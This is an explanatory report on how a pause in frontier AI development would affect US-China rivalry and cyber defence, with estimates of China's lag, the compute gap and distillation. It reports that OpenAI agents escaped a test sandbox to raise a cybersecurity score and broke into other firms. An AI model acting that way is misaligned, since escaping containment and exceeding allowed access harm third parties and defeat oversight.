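# How a pause in frontier AI development would affect rivalry between states and cyber defence

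## What would a pause in frontier AI development involve?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field, and Chinese companies are roughly half a year behind. A pause would halt work to make frontier models more capable, but safety research could continue. People could also keep using existing models, as the podcast host Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Many people mistakenly imagine that a slowdown would mean switching off ChatGPT.

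Until 2026, the advocates of a pause were mainly campaigners and academics. That year the heads of several leading companies backed a milder version, and their opponents replied that China would take the lead. A second worry is how a pause would affect cyber defenders, who increasingly rely on frontier models to find flaws before attackers do.

### How companies make a frontier model

Developing a frontier model begins with research, in which engineers test ideas about a model's design, data and training in small experiments and keep the ones that work. The next stage is pretraining, a single very large run in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and code for weeks or months. The run adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In a later stage of training, much of it reinforcement learning,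 the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored automatically, and it is rewarded for success.

All this takes compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them, and electricity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient of a frontier model. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes the same point with a three-level scheme, in which companies use compute to train models and then use the models in applications. The country with more chips therefore tends to have better models, though it may still lag in using them.

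AI companies first use a finished model internally. Staff test it and increasingly use it to build its successor. Claude already writes over 80% of Anthropic's code. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, and the companies describe what they have now as an early, partial form of it.

Release comes last. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models that stay on their own servers. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall these models once they are published. Release also helps competitors, who can train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. They can start collecting those outputs on the day the stronger model goes on sale.

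### Forms of restraint

A company or a government can intervene at any of these stages, and the public argument often runs the different interventions together.

| Form of restraint | Research | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Safety work only | No stronger models | Existing models | Existing models |
| Pacing | Slower, above all where AI does the research | Slower | Within limits | After more checks |
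| Release delay | Full speed | Full speed | Unrestricted | Later |
| Halt to one line of research | Stops in that line | Continues elsewhere | Barred for that purpose | Continues |

The strictest proposals are for a pause with no end date. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, quoted in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on frontier development.

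Pacing is harder to define. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, complained that the word could cover many different policies, and proposed a conditional version. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to serving existing models to more people, developing new applications, or researching safety and society's defences. Capability could still grow much faster under such a rule than it does today. People who favour pacing may therefore disagree about whether anything should slow down this year.

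In a release delay, a company withholds a finished model from the public for a time but continues building the next one. This does not slow the growth of capability, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes it from pacing. Rivals have less to copy, but the company has a stronger model than anyone outside can use. IFP lists a widening gap of this kind among the risks of automated research because it could give one firm a large advantage in cyber operations or economic power.

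Proposals for a halt most often target research on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted a weak form of the idea. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on later models, except for safety work. The article says Anthropic made this rule public in November, along with a delay of at least six weeks to its next big training run. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

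How much any of these measures would disadvantage a developer depends on who else adopts them. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its competitors. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI acknowledged this pressure in its own rules in 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A national government can remove this disadvantage between domestic companies by requiring all of them to adopt the same measures. The US government already has some power to do so. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, it used export-control law in June 2026 to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks.

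A company or country can pause unilaterally, whatever its rivals do, but a national rule would not bind foreign developers. If allied countries act together, the rule covers more developers, and the same governments can coordinate their controls on chipmaking equipment. Only a coordinated pause, which rivals agree to observe together, would also bind China, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

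### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), from the free-market think tank AEI, countered that dystopian thinking about AI was most in need of a pause. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The proposed ban had no fixed length and did not cover weaker systems.

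Company leaders were not yet ready to join a pause. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the industry could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace (Observer, *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration*, 2026). On the same panel, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought a slowdown was desirable but said it would take some coordination.

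Support for a slowdown grew over the next six months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* attributes this to a series of disclosures by AI companies. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June the company became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a closed test environment while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. They reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies, including the AI hosting firm Hugging Face.

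About a week later, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,300 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories say that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

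The open letter asks for preparation. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary by thezvi, a blogger who supports the letter, argues that this modest request and the choice of "pacing" over "pause" let people sign who doubt that the time to slow down has come. The signatories' comments support this. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

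### Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei went further and asked for a slower rate of progress now. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build AI. The Hugging Face break-in also made him fear that, within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

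Amodei was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align their models (make them reliably pursue the goals their makers intend) and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, because researchers would have had little to study. He calls present models a "gold mine" for such study, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

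His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, a team from an outside body such as the testing organisation METR. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes desks, badges and laptops for them, and access close to that of the company's own risk staff. They would check whether the company trains and safeguards its models as it claims to. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
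2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who make such agreements may break antitrust law, so this step needs government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei would start with narrow bans, such as one on AI help with biological weapons, and move on to shared testing and perhaps a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a full global pause unlikely, since cheating would pay enormously and compliance would be very hard to verify.

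According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), the lead of American companies over Chinese ones limits how far the democracies can slow down by themselves in the second step. If they slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects could move ahead, which Amodei regards as a significant national security risk.

A lead here means the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. If American companies had a six-month lead and stopped entirely while Chinese companies kept up their present speed, the lead would run out in six months. If the American companies instead worked at half speed, it would last a year. This calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, but ChinaTalk argues that a good deal of it does. Catch-up time, the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped today, can therefore differ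 from the lead.

Amodei wants to pace frontier AI development while keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible, to give them "breathing room", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and act against smuggling, theft and unauthorised distillation. A columnist in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. The United States can do both only if the controls slow China more than pacing slows the United States. Beijing dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering.

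### The first American reactions

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay almost immediately, and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also responded favourably. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe.

President Trump responded the next day that the United States was ahead of China. The Business Times' *Whoever wins AI wins* quotes him as saying, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September he called the fears a hoax and wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett, however, called Amodei's safety steps "pretty sensible".

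David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied that companies frightened by their own models could stop building them without anyone's permission. He suspected them of wanting rules that would shut out newer competitors, and of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Anthropic does have a commercial interest here, since it was preparing to list its shares when the essay appeared and tighter chip controls would hamper its Chinese competitors. But even if Sacks is right about the companies' motives, that doesn't show how a slowdown would affect the American lead.

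### The two objections

Those who fear a Chinese lead argue that the American lead is too short to survive a useful pause. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by Rodriguez, quotes Sacks as putting it at "only six to nine months", so that "every month counts". Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety work. On these figures, a unilateral pause long enough to be useful would lose the lead, and the Chinese government has rejected any suggestion of slowing down. The danger is worse if AI speeds up AI research, because the country that gets there first may pull away, and its rival could not catch up simply by resuming work. The world would still get the dangerous technology, only a little later and from an authoritarian state, and the United States would have given up the advantage that might have brought that state to the negotiating table. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call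 to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

The cyber defence objection to a pause would apply even if no state gained on any other. Attackers would keep the models they have, including open-weight ones, and developers outside the pause would go on supplying better ones. Rodriguez expects a Chinese model to equal Mythos within months. Because an attacker needs only one flaw, defenders have to find and repair as many as possible across everything an organisation runs. They can manage that only if they get the stronger model first and have time to use it. Once frontier development stops, that head start shrinks each month until attackers have the same tools. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* reports that Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company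 Palo Alto Networks and so has a commercial interest, warned in September that today's models can favour attackers. If he is right, a pause now would hold defenders at the point where they are weakest.

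## How far behind American AI models are Chinese ones?

Most published measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models five to eight months behind the best American ones, close to the "six to nine months" that Sacks cited. Other estimates from the same year ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from how people convert test scores into time, which those who quote the numbers seldom explain.

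### How a score becomes a number of months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming jobs, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Each benchmark covers only a few skills, so researchers combine many of them into a single scale. One widely used scale is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126 on this index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

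Analysts measure how many months a Chinese model is behind by finding the date when an American model first reached the same score. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points. GPT-5 had scored slightly lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model to reach that level, with 153.5 points on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

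Five months is the low end, because companies release models every few months and scores rise in jumps. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost two points above 151.6. If progress had been smooth, an American model would have reached 151.6 between GPT-5's release in August and Gemini's in November, so the lag was between five and eight and a half months. Some analysts report both ends of such a range. Others draw a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measure the gap in months.

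A gap in points can also be converted directly into months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones (those whose developers keep the parameters to themselves) from January to May 2026. It found an average gap of 8 points on Epoch's index, or four months, which works out at two points a month. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this rate could give a rough estimate of China's lag, although it was calculated for open-weight models rather than Chinese ones.

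The rate varies, however. OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which was also a gain of about 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little over one point a month. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best American model in Epoch's data was 6 points ahead of it, a lead of three months at the faster rate and five at the slower one. Comparing release dates avoids having to choose a rate.

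### Epoch's series and the US government's tests

The longest record is Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, which covers 2023 to December 2025. Throughout that period, the top model on its index was American. By its estimate, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This comparison is the usual source for the claim that China is about half a year behind, but it doesn't include the models that caused excitement in 2026.

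The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, on nine benchmarks. The benchmarks covered five equally weighted subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI combined the results with a method that examiners developed for human tests, called item response theory. It estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task at the same time, choosing the values that best fit all the observed successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task then depends only on the difference between the two:

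probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has an even chance of success on a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. DeepSeek V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

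CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, so its method deserves scrutiny. It committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. However, outsiders cannot repeat the whole evaluation because some of the tasks are secret.

In July the same centre assessed GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, putting it six months behind. The lag appears to have shrunk by two months since April, but the change is hard to interpret because CAISI had dropped its tests of abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly.

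### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites. The result came from Arena, which ranks models by whose answers people prefer. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind the same two American models, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only a week earlier.

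Some analysts concluded that China had drawn level, including Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI, who published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* cites his view that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a gap of six to eight months.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) tested the claim by converting Kimi K3's scores on two indexes into months behind American models. On the Artificial Analysis index, American models had reached the same level only 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of American models from February and March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Measured against trend lines instead of individual models, the lags were 2.9 and 6.1 months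 respectively.

The blogger trusts Epoch's index more as a measure of general ability because Artificial Analysis sets the weight of each benchmark by hand, and agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its total. The Artificial Analysis index is a better guide to everyday usefulness. Epoch's figure for Kimi K3 is uncertain too, because it rests on only a few benchmarks. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2 points, and American models passed those scores about seven and three months before Kimi K3 appeared. Kimi K3 had therefore probably not caught up, and a lag of around five months fits the data better than one of three. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi personally guessed that the lag was at least four months and most likely six.

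Kimi K3 was also much stronger at some tasks than at others. The Decoder reports a front-end coding rating of 1,679 for Kimi K3, against 1,631 for Fable 5, the first time a Chinese model had led that ranking. It solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved nearly 90%. British and American government testers also placed it "significantly below" the leading American models in hacking.

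That finding comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot's launch material listed 35 benchmarks, none of which tested hacking. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested either vision or work as an agent, and none tested biology or chemistry. The apparent American lead ranged from none in web design to very large in mathematics.

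### Why small score gaps can hide long lags

Several of the most quoted comparisons give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put it at 2.7% and described it as "effectively closed". In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a similar finding by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, which does research for investors. Lea compared scores on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. The best Chinese score was 15% below the best American one early in the year and 9% below it in May. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the difference was 3%, with DeepSeek scoring 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4.

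The same difference in ability can produce a large or small gap in such percentages, depending on how hard the test is. Under CAISI's formula, GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek V4 means its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easier task that DeepSeek V4 solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time, a gap of under 5 percentage points.

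CAISI's actual results follow this pattern. On three sets of school competition problems, DeepSeek V4 was never more than 3 points behind GPT-5.5, because both models got nearly everything right. On a much harder test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%. As models improve, they approach full marks on any fixed test, so the gap in scores shrinks even if the weaker model is still as many months behind. This may partly explain Lea's figures. Those figures also compare only the best model from each country, so they don't show that just three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

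### Tuning for public tests

Developers train their models for the public benchmarks that customers and investors look at. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that mild tuning of this kind is standard across the industry and that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they lag. Chinese developers have a particular reason to do so. Z.ai, for example, has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, and a high place on the Artificial Analysis index can move its share price.

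On tests that DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were about two months old, but CAISI put the gap at eight months. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. When CAISI ran a well-known public coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a coding test that CAISI wrote and has never published, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

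PortBench is harder, which would widen the gap, but difficulty doesn't explain all of it. If only difficulty differed, GPT-5.5's advantage in odds would be about the same on both tests, but it is roughly 1.4 to 1 on the public test and 5 to 1 on the secret one. Tuning is a likely cause, though the tests also require somewhat different skills, since one involves repairing existing programs and the other involves translating a whole program into another language.

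Most benchmarks also ignore how much text a model produces and how much it costs to run, which can favour either side in the comparison. thezvi notes that Kimi K3's published results all came from its maximum effort setting, at which it typically produces far more text than its American rivals do on similar tests. Chinese models are still often cheap to run. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August 2026 newsletter article, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis tasks at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34 per task.

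### Models that companies keep in-house

All the lags above measure the time between public releases, but a company may have used its model for months before releasing it. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so release dates understate the American lead. The article adds two months to account for this, which would raise Epoch's average lag from seven months to nine. The two months are the author's personal estimate, and no one outside the companies has the data to check it.

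Claude Mythos Preview is an example of such a delay. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, though that version may not have been final. The public did not get a model of the same class, Fable 5, until June. During the same months, scaling01 thought longer safety testing at American companies might add about one month to the measured gap, half of ChinaTalk's figure.

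In-house models matter a great deal for a pause because companies use them to build the next generation. A country could be seven months ahead in the models its companies sell and nine months ahead in the models its researchers use. The difference between these two leads could shrink if Chinese companies begin to hold models back for safety reasons or to protect them from copying, because their release dates would then understate their progress too.

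### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

Later in 2026, 80,000 Hours, the organisation behind Rodriguez's podcast, put the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. The estimates below are in months and ordered by date.

| Chinese model | Release | Source of the estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 2023–2025 | Epoch's US–China series | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Epoch's scores and release dates | 5 to 8.5 |
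| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Leading models | Late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | 6.5 |

The figures fall from April to July and then rise again. Neither change means much, because the choice of index alone moved Kimi K3's lag by more than three months, as much as the whole fall from April to July on the other measures.

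The lag also depends on when it is measured. By definition, it grows by a month for every month in which China releases nothing better, and it drops when a stronger Chinese model appears. Analysts usually measure it just after a major Chinese release, when it is shortest. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index in July. If it had still been China's best model in mid-September, the lag would have been about seven months, even if neither country had sped up or slowed down. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that by then Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models.

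The autumn figures conflict. Lea's LiveBench comparison showed the narrowest gap yet in early October. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points on Epoch's index and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were higher still, more than 10 points above Kimi K3's preliminary score from July. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That 18-point gap can't be compared directly with the 3-point gap in August, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between. The change is why Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 points less than the older Kimi K3 had in the summer. The "nine months" in Ahmed's headline is a projection of what tighter American restrictions might do.

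The longer trends also conflict. scaling01's July extrapolation has Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's. Edwards and Emberson found that the lag of open-weight models had grown slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four. The data are consistent with a lag that has fluctuated around half a year since 2023, but are too noisy to establish a lasting trend in either direction. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed China behind, yet the belief that it is catching up has persisted. She attributes its persistence partly to anxiety about other Chinese strengths, such as electricity supply and the number of engineers.

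The gap in ability can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. According to Epoch AI, progress at the frontier sped up by about 90% in April 2024. Seven months of progress now adds about 8 points on the index, at a rate of 14 points a year, compared with about 4 points at the earlier rate. A Chinese model that is seven months behind today therefore trails by roughly twice as many points as one that was seven months behind in 2023.

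Catching up can also take longer than the lag. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, although the lag on the same lines was only six months. Catching up takes longer in this forecast because Chinese scores on Epoch's index had been rising more slowly than American ones. The forecast also assumes that Chinese companies will keep improving as fast as they did when they had newer American models to learn from.

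## What keeps Chinese laboratories close to the frontier?

Leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones, yet Chinese models trail by only about half a year. The effect of an American pause depends on how Chinese laboratories keep up with less compute. Those that advance mainly through their own work would continue to advance during a pause, while those that mainly follow American companies would have fewer new advances to follow.

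tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the sources of Chinese capability along these lines. China's own chips, researchers and data are homegrown. Smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training material, espionage and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models in their daily work all derive from the United States.

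### Where Chinese compute comes from

China makes few advanced AI chips. The best ones require machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China is also short of the very fast memory that AI chips need, and US rules have barred its sale to China since December 2024. According to Rodriguez, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips. Feith cites IFP estimates that American production in 2026 will equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei's will equal 62,000 to 160,000, which would give the United States 43 to 111 times as much new computing power as Huawei.

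The gap in the compute that companies can use is much smaller, because China gets so much of its compute from American chips. Rodriguez expects these chips to supply about two-thirds of China's compute by the end of 2027. IFP blames four weaknesses in American policy: approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud rental.

Approved chip sales have helped China less than they could have. In January 2026 Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chip, but Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect domestic chipmakers. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Front companies have had a larger effect. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the working cores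 of chips) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy. These dies gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s, Nvidia's best chip of 2023.

Renting chips abroad is the largest channel. Export rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but did not stop those companies from renting them in other countries, mostly Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a finished model. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand.

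The size of the American advantage in compute depends on what analysts count. The ratio of 16 to one is between the leading laboratories in each country, and it includes the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares whole countries instead. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%, which makes the American share only five times China's.

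A company can be very short of compute and still train one very good model. Heim compares compute to factory equipment, since a firm with few production lines can still make a flagship product but can't make many. DeepSeek's V4 model, for example, was competitive on many tests, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the company lacked the compute to serve it to many customers.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

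The most widely quoted attempt to work out how much distillation contributes comes from IFP. ChinaTalk reports the reasoning in three steps.

1. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months. IFP bases this on scarce evidence, such as experiments in which smaller models learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

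The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that analysts measure.

If each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of lead, the figures imply a simple rule. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

Winning back 6.5 months is then worth two doublings. That is why Rodriguez likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

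The estimated lead depends heavily on the ratio used in the first step. A ratio of 10 would give a lead of 11 months. The AI Futures Project's ratio of five would give seven and a half months, which is close to the lead analysts observe, so there would be almost no difference left for distillation to explain. The higher ratio is probably more appropriate because it compares the companies that train the models.

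The second step assumes that both countries' laboratories turn compute into capability equally well. If Chinese engineers get more out of each chip, the expected lead is shorter than 13 months and distillation explains less of the difference. The third step extrapolates from a few experiments to whole frontier models. Its agreement with the measured lag supports it only weakly, because any other help worth four times the compute would produce the same lag. If American companies are nine months ahead, as ChinaTalk estimates after allowing for unreleased models, distillation and all other factors together explain a difference of only four months.

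IFP's own August report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), gives different figures. It puts the compute advantage at about 10 times, citing forthcoming work, and the present lead at about eight months. It also cites "a US industry estimate" that countering distillation could extend the lead by about seven months, though the industry has an interest in a high number. Saif Khan, one of the report's authors, is more cautious in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. He thinks the gap, which the article puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation.

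| Estimate | American compute advantage | Lead now | Lead without distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, reported by ChinaTalk | 16 times | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| IFP's August report | 10 times | 8 months | 15 months |
| Khan, in Hindustan Times | Not given | 3 to 6 months | Almost 6 to 12 months |

In all three versions, distillation roughly halves the lead, but the versions are not independent because IFP or one of its authors contributed to each.

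### What a copier gains

American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A company that distils a finished model gets the approaches found through this training without doing most of the search itself.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours tougher measures, describes four ways to use a stronger model to train a weaker one. A developer can have the stronger model write new training examples, reveal its chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning before an answer), remove errors from existing data, or grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most for long tasks, because a simple program can check a sum but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a rewritten piece of software still does everything the original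 did.

Small models can improve a great deal by learning from a stronger one. Hindustan Times reports that one DeepSeek model rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. But the gains depend on the size of the model being trained. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares models of different sizes that learned from R1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.1%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.8%. A laboratory therefore needs plenty of its own compute to make full use of what it copies.

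### The disclosed campaigns

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on coding agents. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

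Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. That is at least 20 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to teach R1 by example.

Anthropic's September report described much larger campaigns. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven accused companies and gives these counts for four of them.

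| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | June and July |

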